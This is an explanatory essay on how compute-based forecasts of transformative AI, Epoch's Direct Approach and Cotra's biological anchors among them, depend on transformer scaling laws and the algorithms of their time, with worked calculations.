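# How compute estimates for transformative AI depend on the transformer paradigm

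## What a compute requirement assumes about algorithms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. One way to forecast its arrival is to estimate how much computation it would take to build and when somebody could afford that much. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication, while FLOP/s is a rate, operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does its task well.

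Forecasters count operations partly because data and algorithms have no standard units, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out in a guide to one such forecast. They can also extrapolate from a long record. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which draws on a database of over 3,700 models going back to 1950, reports that more compute, power and data have consistently brought better performance. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the most influential of these forecasts, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she estimates the compute needed to train one model which would bring about the transition if many copies of it ran everywhere.

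People quote compute figures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the numbers are so large. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put a ceiling of $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP on a training run with current chip set-ups, because some steps of training cannot start until others finish, however many chips a developer buys.

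### From a scaling law to a requirement

A compute requirement is the training compute needed to reach a stated level of performance with a stated set of algorithms. To get one, a forecaster needs some rule that connects compute to performance, and the usual rule is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that gives a model's error as a function of its size, data or compute. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use the form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

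$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable, and the other letters are constants from the fit. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so for any budget there is a best split between a bigger model and more data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, work out what that best split implies and turn the formula round, so that it gives the compute needed for a chosen loss:

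$$C(L) = \frac{5.4\times10^{19}}{(L-1.69)^{6.5}}$$

This formula gives the compute needed to reach a given loss. A loss of 2.0 needs about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and a loss of 1.8 about $9\times10^{25}$. Halving the distance to the irreducible loss takes about 90 times more compute. The scaling exponent, which sets how fast this distance shrinks as compute grows, is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Every constant in that formula came from one kind of model on one dataset. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge this and describe their requirements as holding "with current algorithms". A compute requirement therefore depends on both the performance wanted and the algorithm used to reach it, so "AI needs $10^{30}$ FLOP" is incomplete without specifying the algorithm.

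Forecasts of transformative AI are either top-down or brain-based. A top-down estimate extends measured trends in existing models. Epoch's Direct Approach, for instance, estimates how far the loss must fall along a scaling law before an expert could no longer tell the model's long outputs from a person's. A brain-based estimate starts from the computation done by the brain, over a human lifetime or by evolution, and derives the compute needed to train a machine. Brain-based estimates also depend on algorithms. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calls her result "2020 training computation requirements" because the number holds for the methods of that year.

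### What counts as a change of paradigm

In what follows, "paradigm" means the combination of architecture, training recipe and learning signal used to build leading models. A developer can change any one of these without changing the others.

The architecture is the layout of the network. Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers, a 2017 design that relates the parts of a sequence to one another through a mechanism called attention. In language work, transformers displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text step by step and keeps a running memory. The training recipe is how a developer trains a given architecture, including the optimiser that adjusts the parameters and the division of compute between model size and data. A well-known change to the recipe was the Chinchilla rule of 2022, under which size and data grow in equal proportion. The learning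 signal is the feedback during training on how well the model has done. For most of the history of language models, this signal was the next token of existing text. A developer can instead give the model mathematics problems and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer.

Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" to cover both architecture and recipe. Their experiments compare how well models predict text, which holds the learning signal fixed, and exclude reinforcement learning. Most measurements of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, are limited in the same way.

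### Compute-equivalent gain

To say how much better a new algorithm is, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older one. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function. Take an old algorithm $A$, a new algorithm $A'$ and a fixed measure of performance. The gain from $A$ to $A'$ is the function $f$ such that

$$\text{performance of } A' \text{ with compute } \frac{C}{f(C)} \;=\; \text{performance of } A \text{ with compute } C$$

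for every $C$ at which the comparison makes sense. If the old algorithm needs $10^{24}$ FLOP for some result and the new one gets there with $10^{23}$, then $f(10^{24}) = 10$. That single value is a multiplier. People often quote a multiplier as though it described the algorithm everywhere, but it describes the algorithm at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and $f$ may take another value elsewhere.

The gain also depends on the choice of $A$. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers trained with more compute every year, using a mixture-of-experts design in which each input passes through only part of the network. The gain of this series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. If the old algorithm levels off before it reaches the desired performance, no amount of compute would let it catch up, so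 $f$ is undefined there and so is the gain.

Forecasters need the gain because their compute requirements assume the algorithms of a particular date, and algorithms keep improving. They commonly use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 then counts as $10^{27}$ FLOP of 2020-style training. This conversion works if $f$ is constant across scales, but if $f$ changes with scale, a gain measured on today's runs is the wrong number to apply to a requirement many orders of magnitude larger.

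### Three ways a new paradigm can act on an estimate

A new paradigm changes a compute forecast least if it multiplies efficiency by a constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that is twice as efficient at both $10^{15}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP. One test at any scale would be enough to measure the factor. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they changed the optimiser or swapped out several newer components of the transformer at once. A constant gain lowers every compute requirement by the same number of orders of magnitude and leaves the rest of the forecast unchanged.

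A change in the scaling exponent does more damage. Suppose that above the irreducible loss the old algorithm's error falls as $aC^{-p}$ and the new one's as $bC^{-q}$, with $q$ larger than $p$. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

The gain is now a power of compute, and it grows without limit as long as both laws hold. For realistic exponents, we can use the values Gundlach and colleagues fitted: 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Then $1-p/q$ is about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain.

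Suppose the old algorithm needs $10^{22}$ FLOP for one task and $10^{32}$ for another. Suppose also that two new algorithms are each 100 times more efficient than the old one at $10^{22}$ FLOP, a scale at which someone can check.

| Requirement with the old algorithm | With a constant gain of 100 | With the steeper scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP |
| $10^{32}$ FLOP | $10^{30}$ FLOP | about $1.6\times10^{27}$ FLOP |

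The new algorithms were indistinguishable at the scale of the test, but when the original figure is $10^{32}$, their requirements differ by a factor of more than 600, and the steeper law lowers that figure by nearly five orders of magnitude. This is only an illustration, because the exponents come from models of at most 29 million parameters and nobody has checked a power law over such a wide range. The result is also sensitive to the exponents. If the transformer's exponent stays fixed and the gap between the two exponents widens or narrows by a quarter, the last entry in the table moves between about $3\times10^{26}$ and $8\times10^{27}$.

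By the same arithmetic, a new algorithm with the steeper scaling law that only matches the old one at $10^{22}$ FLOP would be about 600 times more efficient at $10^{32}$ FLOP, but less efficient at any scale below $10^{22}$. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility. The next paradigm may therefore be hard to spot early, because a design that loses in small trials may be better at large scale, and finding out takes a lot of compute.

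A new paradigm can also stop loss on text from being a good proxy for what a model can do. Forethought observes that nobody cares about this loss for its own sake, and judges that the greatest single leap of recent years probably came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This training changes the learning signal and improves what the model can do without necessarily improving its prediction of text, so a curve of loss against compute can miss most of the effect. Forethought knows of no study that gives a clean gain function for this training, and it is not obvious how to run one, since the training comes after several other stages that also vary.

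If a new algorithm brings a constant gain or a new exponent, a forecaster can correct the old number once the gain is known. If it changes the learning signal, such a correction may not be possible, because the mapping from loss to ability was an input to the estimate and has changed. A different learning signal could also affect brain-based estimates, through other quantities. Cotra's formula, for example, contains an effective horizon length, which is how much experience a learner needs before it gets one useful signal about how well it did. A different learning signal could change that length or make it a poor description of the training.

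### Best guess or upper bound

People can use the same compute requirement to mean either that transformative AI will probably take about that much compute or that it will take at most that much. The second reading treats the requirement as an upper bound because the method it assumes would still be available if nobody found a better one.

Cotra's number has been read as both a central estimate and an upper bound. Cotra herself thought it worked best as a rough central estimate, because routes she had not modelled that needed less compute would lower the true figure, while various distortions would raise it. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra did the work, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the framework is most useful as a soft upper bound. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he had also called it the best available method for a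 "best guess estimate". One can hold both views by using a separate number for each, as one writer did in the LessWrong discussion *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, with a hard upper bound of about $10^{40}$ FLOP and a central estimate of $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$, both for 2022 algorithms.

Better algorithms affect a compute estimate differently depending on whether it is read as a best guess or an upper bound. Suppose the published figure is $10^{32}$ FLOP and researchers then find a method that follows the steeper law from the table. As a best guess, the figure is now too high by nearly five orders of magnitude, unless the forecaster had already allowed for that much progress. As an upper bound it is still true, since a better method does not increase the compute the old one needs, but it is too loose to be much help in predicting when transformative AI will arrive. The effect of a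 change in learning signal is harder to judge. The bound still holds if models gain abilities that their loss does not reflect, but both the bound and the best guess fail if loss can reach the target without the abilities appearing.

A compute estimate can also be too high because it demands more performance than necessary. Barnett and Besiroglu call their result a soft upper bound for this reason, not because algorithms may improve. They require a model that an expert cannot tell from a human, but a machine can be very good at Go while playing in a way that no human would. Readers of an "upper bound" should therefore check whether it is high because of the algorithms it assumes or the performance it requires.

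Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the bound. He wrote that it assumes the architecture can reach human-level intelligence at all, and he expected the GPT design (OpenAI's series of transformers), scaled up with the training methods of the time, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. His logic is right. If an algorithm stalls below human level, the gain function has no value and no amount of compute gives an upper bound. Karnofsky replied that something not too far from the GPT architecture was a strong contender, and that the assumption Yudkowsky thought "probably false" seemed to him probably true. Progress since then does not cleanly test Yudkowsky's prediction, because developers have changed the learning signal as well as the scale. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* sides mostly with the report against its early challengers, but also says that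 its headline date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. An arrival well before the 2050s would count against Cotra's number as a best guess but would be consistent with it as an upper bound.

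## A top-down estimate: Epoch's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu set out the Direct Approach in February 2023. It is called direct because it derives a compute requirement from a scaling law, without relying on a comparison with the brain. A result from statistics links a model's loss to the number of tokens a judge would have to read to recognise its text as machine-written. If that number exceeds the length of the work, such as a scientific paper, they count the model as good enough to do it.

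This last step is an assumption. Barnett and Besiroglu state it as "indistinguishability implies competence" and trace it to Turing's imitation game. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster. The compute used to train it would then be an upper bound on the compute needed for grandmaster chess, since copying a person's play so closely should be at least as hard as playing equally well.

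### From excess loss to a judge's verdict

The scaling law is the loss formula from the previous section, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. With the constants they printed, it reads

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

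They interpret the first term, the irreducible loss, as the entropy of natural text, or its inherent unpredictability. The second is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained transformer has because it has only $N$ parameters. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

The sum of the last two terms is the excess loss, $\Delta L$. If the first term is the entropy of text, the excess loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average token gives about whether a person or the model wrote it. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

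Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any text. The judge starts at even odds, updates by Bayes' rule after every token, and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way. That is odds of 9 to 1, which takes $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats to reach. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net evidence for the right answer is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76 nats. At $\Delta L$ nats per token, that takes an average of $1.76/\Delta L$ tokens.

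No human expert reads this well. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence a person takes from each token by a constant, the slowdown factor $S$, which gives

$$K \approx \frac{1.76\,S}{\Delta L}$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens a human judge needs. A slowdown of 50 can mean that the judge updates at a fiftieth of the ideal speed, or that the judge notices only one clue in fifty. Both readings give the same average.

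The derivation assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text and show up in any long enough sample. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that real language is not like this, because a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back. The simplification matters most for long documents. If the last page of a paper contradicts a claim on the first, the contradiction adds very little to the average loss per token, but it might be enough for a careful reader to reject the paper.

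### A worked example

The approach needs a value for $S$ and a value for $K$, and both come from guesses that Barnett and Besiroglu collected among Epoch's staff. The 15th and 85th percentiles are 9.85 and 289 for the slowdown, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for the required length. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens. The excess loss the model must reach is then

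$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1.76 \times 53.4}{21{,}060} \approx 0.00445$$

Putting this distance into the formula for $C(L)$ from the previous section gives

$$C \approx \frac{5.4\times10^{19}}{0.00445^{\,6.5}} \approx 10^{35}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about $5.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP. For that much compute, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.24. An ideal judge would recognise such a model after seven or eight tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would do so after about 390. To go unrecognised by that human judge for 21,000 tokens, a model would need an excess loss 54 times smaller.

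The estimate is very sensitive to the two guesses. Halving the excess loss takes about 90 times more compute, so doubling the required length or halving the slowdown also multiplies the requirement by about 90. A slowdown of 289 and a length of 3,129 tokens, the easy end of both ranges, give a requirement below $10^{25}$ FLOP, about three times the compute of PaLM. The hard end of both gives more than $10^{45}$ FLOP. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 70% of the distribution still runs from about $10^{28}$ to $10^{42}$ FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu criticize Cotra's estimate for spanning over 20 orders of magnitude, but theirs is no narrower until they account for the fact that runs of around $10^{25}$ FLOP have not produced transformative AI.

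They argue that experiments could shrink this uncertainty, and they describe one for the slowdown. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. Researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number the ideal judge would need. The paper reports no results from such a trial. In an interactive forecast built on the approach, Epoch AI kept almost the same range and described the slowdown as perhaps the most subjective parameter.

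The required length has a slightly firmer basis. Epoch AI chose science as the task because automating it would probably transform the economy, and estimated that the average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Its midpoint for the required length, 21,000 tokens, is nearly four papers. If one paper is enough, the compute requirement falls from $10^{35}$ to about $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP.

### Where the transformer enters

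The statistics do not depend on architecture, so the judge's arithmetic would be the same for an LSTM or a design not yet invented. The estimate depends on the transformer through the scaling law, which Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge "only applies to the model and dataset used in that paper".

The exponents matter most. The scaling exponent of about 0.15 from the previous section is $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or 0.154 with the printed constants. Suppose a new architecture made this combined exponent 10% larger, 0.169, but left the excess loss at Chinchilla's budget unchanged. The further 54-fold cut in excess loss would then take $1.8\times10^{10}$ times Chinchilla's compute instead of $1.9\times10^{11}$ times, and the requirement would fall about tenfold, from $1.1\times10^{35}$ to $1.0\times10^{34}$ FLOP. A 10% smaller exponent would raise the requirement about eighteenfold.

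A 10% change is well within the uncertainty that Epoch AI allows. Its interactive forecast uses a standard deviation of 0.05 for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and raising $\beta$ alone by one standard deviation increases the combined exponent by 9%.

The constants have already moved by more than this without any change of architecture. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. The team included Barnett, so he and Besiroglu, who wrote the Direct Approach together, were checking the law on which it depends. The team recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and found that the printed formula did not fit them. This was partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded $\beta$ to 0.28 in print, when their own value was 0.2849. Their fitting software had also stopped too early, because it averaged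 the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this.

Redoing the worked example with the corrected constants gives a requirement about 400 times smaller. The rounding accounts for a factor of about two, and the faulty fit accounts for the rest. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had meanwhile fitted the same formula to runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and its constants give nearly the same answer as the corrected ones. All three rows below use the same judge and the same 21,000 tokens.

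| Source of the constants | Combined exponent | Compute required | Training tokens required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.154 | $1.1\times10^{35}$ FLOP | $4.6\times10^{18}$ |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | $2.8\times10^{32}$ FLOP | $2.3\times10^{16}$ |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 data | 0.176 | $3.3\times10^{32}$ FLOP | $3.3\times10^{16}$ |

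A fitting error inflated the $10^{35}$ estimate by two and a half orders of magnitude. Correcting that error gives $3\times10^{32}$, but I would not call this the true value on the basis of that correction alone.

The Direct Approach still has to extrapolate the corrected fit to compute budgets far larger than those of the training runs used to produce it. The fit's least certain constant is the irreducible loss, and the entire interpretation of excess loss depends on it.

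That constant is the irreducible loss, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, instead of the published 1.69. Under their fit, no amount of compute reaches a loss of 1.8, whereas the original constants implied that about $9\times10^{25}$ FLOP would be enough. The worked example requires a model to come within 0.0045 of the irreducible loss, but the standard error of the irreducible loss is nearly seven times as large.

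The floor may also be higher than the entropy of text. It is the level that one family of transformers appears to be approaching, and Barnett has granted that a limited context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, gives reason to think such models would never quite reach the entropy. If the floor were only 0.005 nats above the entropy, a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would recognise even an infinitely large, fully trained transformer after about 19,000 tokens, so no amount of compute would meet the target of 21,000. An architecture with a longer memory might have a lower floor, but a difference that small can't be detected from the published runs.

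Evidence suggests that the formula extrapolates poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that it describes the original data well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions get worse the further the predicted runs are in compute from the fitted ones. In four comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error in far extrapolation was three to seven times its error inside the fitted range. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves noticed a slight curvature that a pure power law leaves out. All these tests cover a much smaller range than the eleven orders of magnitude between Chinchilla and $10^{35}$ FLOP.

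The law has held up better as a guide to dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. But the Direct Approach requires the loss a model will reach, which a developer can get the ratio right without knowing.

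Finally, the estimate depends on the transformer paradigm through the next-token objective. Excess loss measures how far a model's text is from human text, but reinforcement learning can make a model more useful while making it easier to recognise as a machine, and the model would then do worse on the judge's test.

### More text than there is

With the printed constants, the best use of $1.1\times10^{35}$ FLOP is to train a model with $4\times10^{15}$ parameters on $4.6\times10^{18}$ tokens. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate of about $4\times10^{14}$ tokens for the stock of high-quality human text, so the run would need about 11,500 times that amount.

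The formula requires less data with the corrected constants, but $2.3\times10^{16}$ tokens is still nearly 60 times the stock. A bigger model can't make up for the missing text. In the formula, an infinitely large model trained once on all $4\times10^{14}$ tokens would still have an excess loss of 0.033 with the printed constants and 0.0095 with the corrected ones, both above the target of 0.0045.

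The gap narrows if one average paper of 5,600 tokens is long enough. If the corrected constants are also right, the requirement is about $1.6\times10^{29}$ FLOP and $6\times10^{14}$ tokens, only 1.5 times the estimated stock of tokens. But real training runs would probably need more tokens than the formula gives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a smaller one on more tokens.

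The scaling law does not cover training on repeated text, the obvious remedy for the shortage. Hoffmann and colleagues worked in what they call the infinite data regime, where the corpus contains more tokens than the model trains on. With the printed constants, a model restricted to the existing stock of text would have to train on every token about 11,500 times, and their runs provide no evidence of how much a model would gain from that much repetition.

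*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. It expects progress to continue through synthetic data, transfer from fields where data are plentiful, and methods that learn more from each token. One problem with synthetic data, mentioned in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, is the difficulty of reproducing the diversity of human language. Any of these approaches, if it works, will change the training recipe or the learning signal, so the constants fitted in 2022 will no longer describe the training.

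Epoch AI's forecast gives the requirement of $10^{35}$ FLOP in effective compute, so better algorithms can supply much of it and the physical training run can be far smaller. That is a fair reply to the objection that a run of this size is impossible. It also means that the number describes a hypothetical run with old methods and an unlimited supply of new text.

### How soft is the upper bound?

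Epoch AI presents the result as a soft upper bound because someone may find a more efficient way to automate high-quality reasoning than training large models to emulate people. It adds that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time, remain the dominant approach.

Better algorithms make the upper bound looser but leave it valid, whereas an error in the scaling law can put the true requirement above the stated one. The 2024 correction lowered the estimate, so the old figure was still a valid bound, but an error in the other direction would have made it false. If the loss curve flattens somewhere between Chinchilla and the target, or if the lowest achievable loss is slightly above the entropy of text, the old method cannot reach the target and there is no upper bound. A shortage of text has a similar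 effect, because the bound assumes that developers could fall back on the old method if they found nothing better. With the midpoint values, they could not do so unless they found a substitute as good as fresh human writing.

The link from indistinguishability to competence can also fail, and here the estimate depends heavily on the slowdown factor. A model that passes for 21,000 tokens with a human judge would fail with an ideal judge after about 395, which is less than a page. Requiring an ideal judge would raise the compute requirement to about $2\times10^{46}$ FLOP. The estimate is eleven orders of magnitude lower because it assumes that whatever a human expert overlooks does not matter. Some of it surely does not, such as a slight preference for certain words. But an expert can also overlook a faulty step in a proof, and excess loss measures both kinds of difference in the same unit.

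The assumption is most convincing where the text is the whole product. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of long, original programs that resemble human ones in every relevant respect, including whether they compile. It is hard to see how a model could write those without being able to program. The assumption is less convincing for science, because a reader cannot always tell from a paper whether anyone performed the experiments it reports. A model might write papers that experts accept for their full length and still be unable to discover anything.

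The upper bound is "soft" for more reasons than the prospect of better algorithms. The figure is a bound only if the power law continues, its floor is very close to the entropy of text, new data keep arriving, and human judges miss nothing important. None of these conditions is absurd, but nobody has tested them near the scale in question.

Barnett's own central figures were lower than the worked example. The previous section gave his hard upper bound of $10^{40}$ FLOP and his central range of $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$, both for 2022 algorithms. Later in 2023 he moved the original distribution down by a few orders of magnitude because it described an upper bound. This centred his estimate on about $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. The change of year hardly affects the comparison, because he estimated that one FLOP with 2023 algorithms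 was equivalent to about two with 2022 algorithms.

Epoch AI used a formula to make a similar adjustment. Its forecast multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and $10^{25}$ FLOP by 5/7, which reduces $10^{35}$ FLOP to about $10^{32}$. Both adjustments predate the corrected scaling law. Applying the same formula to the corrected figure of $2.8\times10^{32}$ FLOP gives about $2\times10^{30}$.

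## A brain-based estimate: Cotra's biological anchors

The Direct Approach clearly depends on transformers, because it starts from measurements of them. Cotra starts from the human brain, whose properties don't depend on machine learning methods. But studying the brain doesn't show how much training a machine needs, so she estimated that using evidence from the neural networks of 2020.

### How much computation a brain does

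To estimate the brain's computing power, Cotra drew on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study by a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the brain does. One of his methods scales up from parts of the brain, such as the retina, whose work existing software can roughly imitate. Another calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that physics allows for a computation. He gives most weight to a third method, which estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance.

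A human brain has about $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of $10^{13}$ to $2\times10^{15}$ signals a second. Carlsmith finds anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s plausible, which ranges from one operation per signal at the lowest count to about 50 at the highest. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ below 10%.

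Carlsmith says that none of his methods finds the minimum compute needed, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. He also does not assume that neurons perform anything like floating-point operations, or that brains and computers share an architecture. His figure holds only "given the right software", which he warns may be very hard to create.

Cotra raised the figure tenfold, to about $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words of text for a language model. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person and uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s therefore uses the same amount of compute per subjective second as the brain.

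The factor of ten is Cotra's judgement of how the architectures of 2020 compared with the brain, so even this first input depends partly on the state of machine learning at the time. She also cites an informal comparison by Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, in which human technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts.

### From running a model to training it

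Training a model takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier whose training took about a billion times more computation than classifying one picture. Cotra's formula for the training cost is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the compute per subjective second and $H$ is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The last part, $KP^{\alpha}$, is the number of data points a model with $P$ parameters needs. Each data point is a stretch of experience of length $H$, long enough to provide one useful signal.

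Cotra applies the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a network sized between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with $3\times10^9$ parameters and $10^{11}$ FLOP per subjective second. The horizon is one hour, or 3,600 seconds, because people take hours to learn a game well. With her values of 1,700 for $K$ and 0.8 for $\alpha$, training takes about $6.5\times10^{10}$ hour-long data points and $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. (Her printed calculation shows $10^{11}$ where the parameter count should be, but her answer matches $3\times10^9$.) She estimated the cost at 200 million dollars in 2020 prices, which would explain why nobody had trained such a model.

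Cotra needs to estimate $P$, the number of parameters, for a transformative model at the scale of the brain. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, the run through the network that produces one output. Cotra assumes that 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be fast enough, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and read, and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, which implies $3\times10^{14}$ parameters.

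This number falls within the range for the brain's synapses, but only the pace of computation used to derive it comes from biology. The amount of computation per parameter comes from scaling up the largest networks of the time, "e.g. transformer architectures" in Cotra's words. The estimate depends on a wider family of networks than the transformer, because recurrent networks such as the LSTM also keep a roughly fixed ratio of computation to parameters as they grow. Cotra names two kinds of system that depart from the usual ratio. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters, while mixture-of-experts models use only a small fraction of their parameters in each pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, a forecaster has to choose whether "brain-sized" refers to the computation or to the parameters, and the formula gives a different answer for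 each.

Cotra derived the data law, $KP^{\alpha}$, entirely from machine learning, using theory and experiments on how much data networks of different sizes needed. At $3\times10^{14}$ parameters, the law gives $6.5\times10^{14}$ data points, or about two per parameter. Adding 0.1 to $\alpha$ at this size, while keeping $K$ the same, would multiply both the data and the training compute by 28.

Because $P$ rises in proportion to $F$, the estimate of the brain's compute affects the result twice. A tenfold increase in $F$ multiplies the compute per subjective second by ten and the data required by $10^{0.8}$, so training takes about 63 times more compute. Carlsmith's plausible range of four orders of magnitude therefore becomes a range of about seven orders of magnitude in training compute. For the same reason, Cotra's tenfold allowance for the architectures of 2020 raises the final requirement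 by nearly two orders of magnitude.

### How long the learner waits for feedback

Cotra calls the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers values from one second to 32 years, a range of nine orders of magnitude, and her estimate of training compute scales in proportion to the value chosen.

The short end of the range is based on existing networks. Cotra describes a model that handles customer-service calls and would learn much of what it needs by predicting the next word. Even when the model gives a customer a wrong answer, the mistake often becomes clear within a sentence or two, long before the call ends.

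Her case for long horizons is partly biological. She argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She doubted that researchers would soon write a learning algorithm that good, because stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters slightly after each batch of examples, had not become dramatically more data-efficient over decades. She thought they would have to use meta-learning, in which gradient descent finds a model with its own, better way of learning. Natural selection did something similar, and probably needed a generation of months or years to favour the better of two learners. Generation times enter the estimate only because Cotra expected gradient descent to remain inefficient. If researchers invented a learning rule as efficient as a person's, her main reason for a long horizon would disappear.

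Most tasks mix skills with short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends on how well the short-horizon skills transfer to the long-horizon ones. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction $q$ of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if $q$ is 0.8 and 4.4 years if $q$ is 0.2. The longer horizon would require about 150,000 times as much training compute, and nobody knew the right value of $q$.

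Cotra split the range into three hypotheses, which she calls neural network anchors. Dividing her median for each hypothesis by $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second gives the amount of experience it implies, shown here in 32-year human lifetimes.

| Horizon | Median requirement | Experience in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ FLOP | a million lifetimes | 20% |
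| Medium: 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ FLOP | three billion lifetimes | 30% |
| Long: 12 days to 32 years | $10^{38}$ FLOP | ten trillion lifetimes | 15% |

The medians come from a probability distribution for each input. Multiplying the central values instead gives $2\times10^{32}$, $2\times10^{35}$ and $2\times10^{38}$ FLOP, which are 2 to 20 times higher than the medians. Summaries of the report differ from it. Epoch AI's, for instance, gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%.

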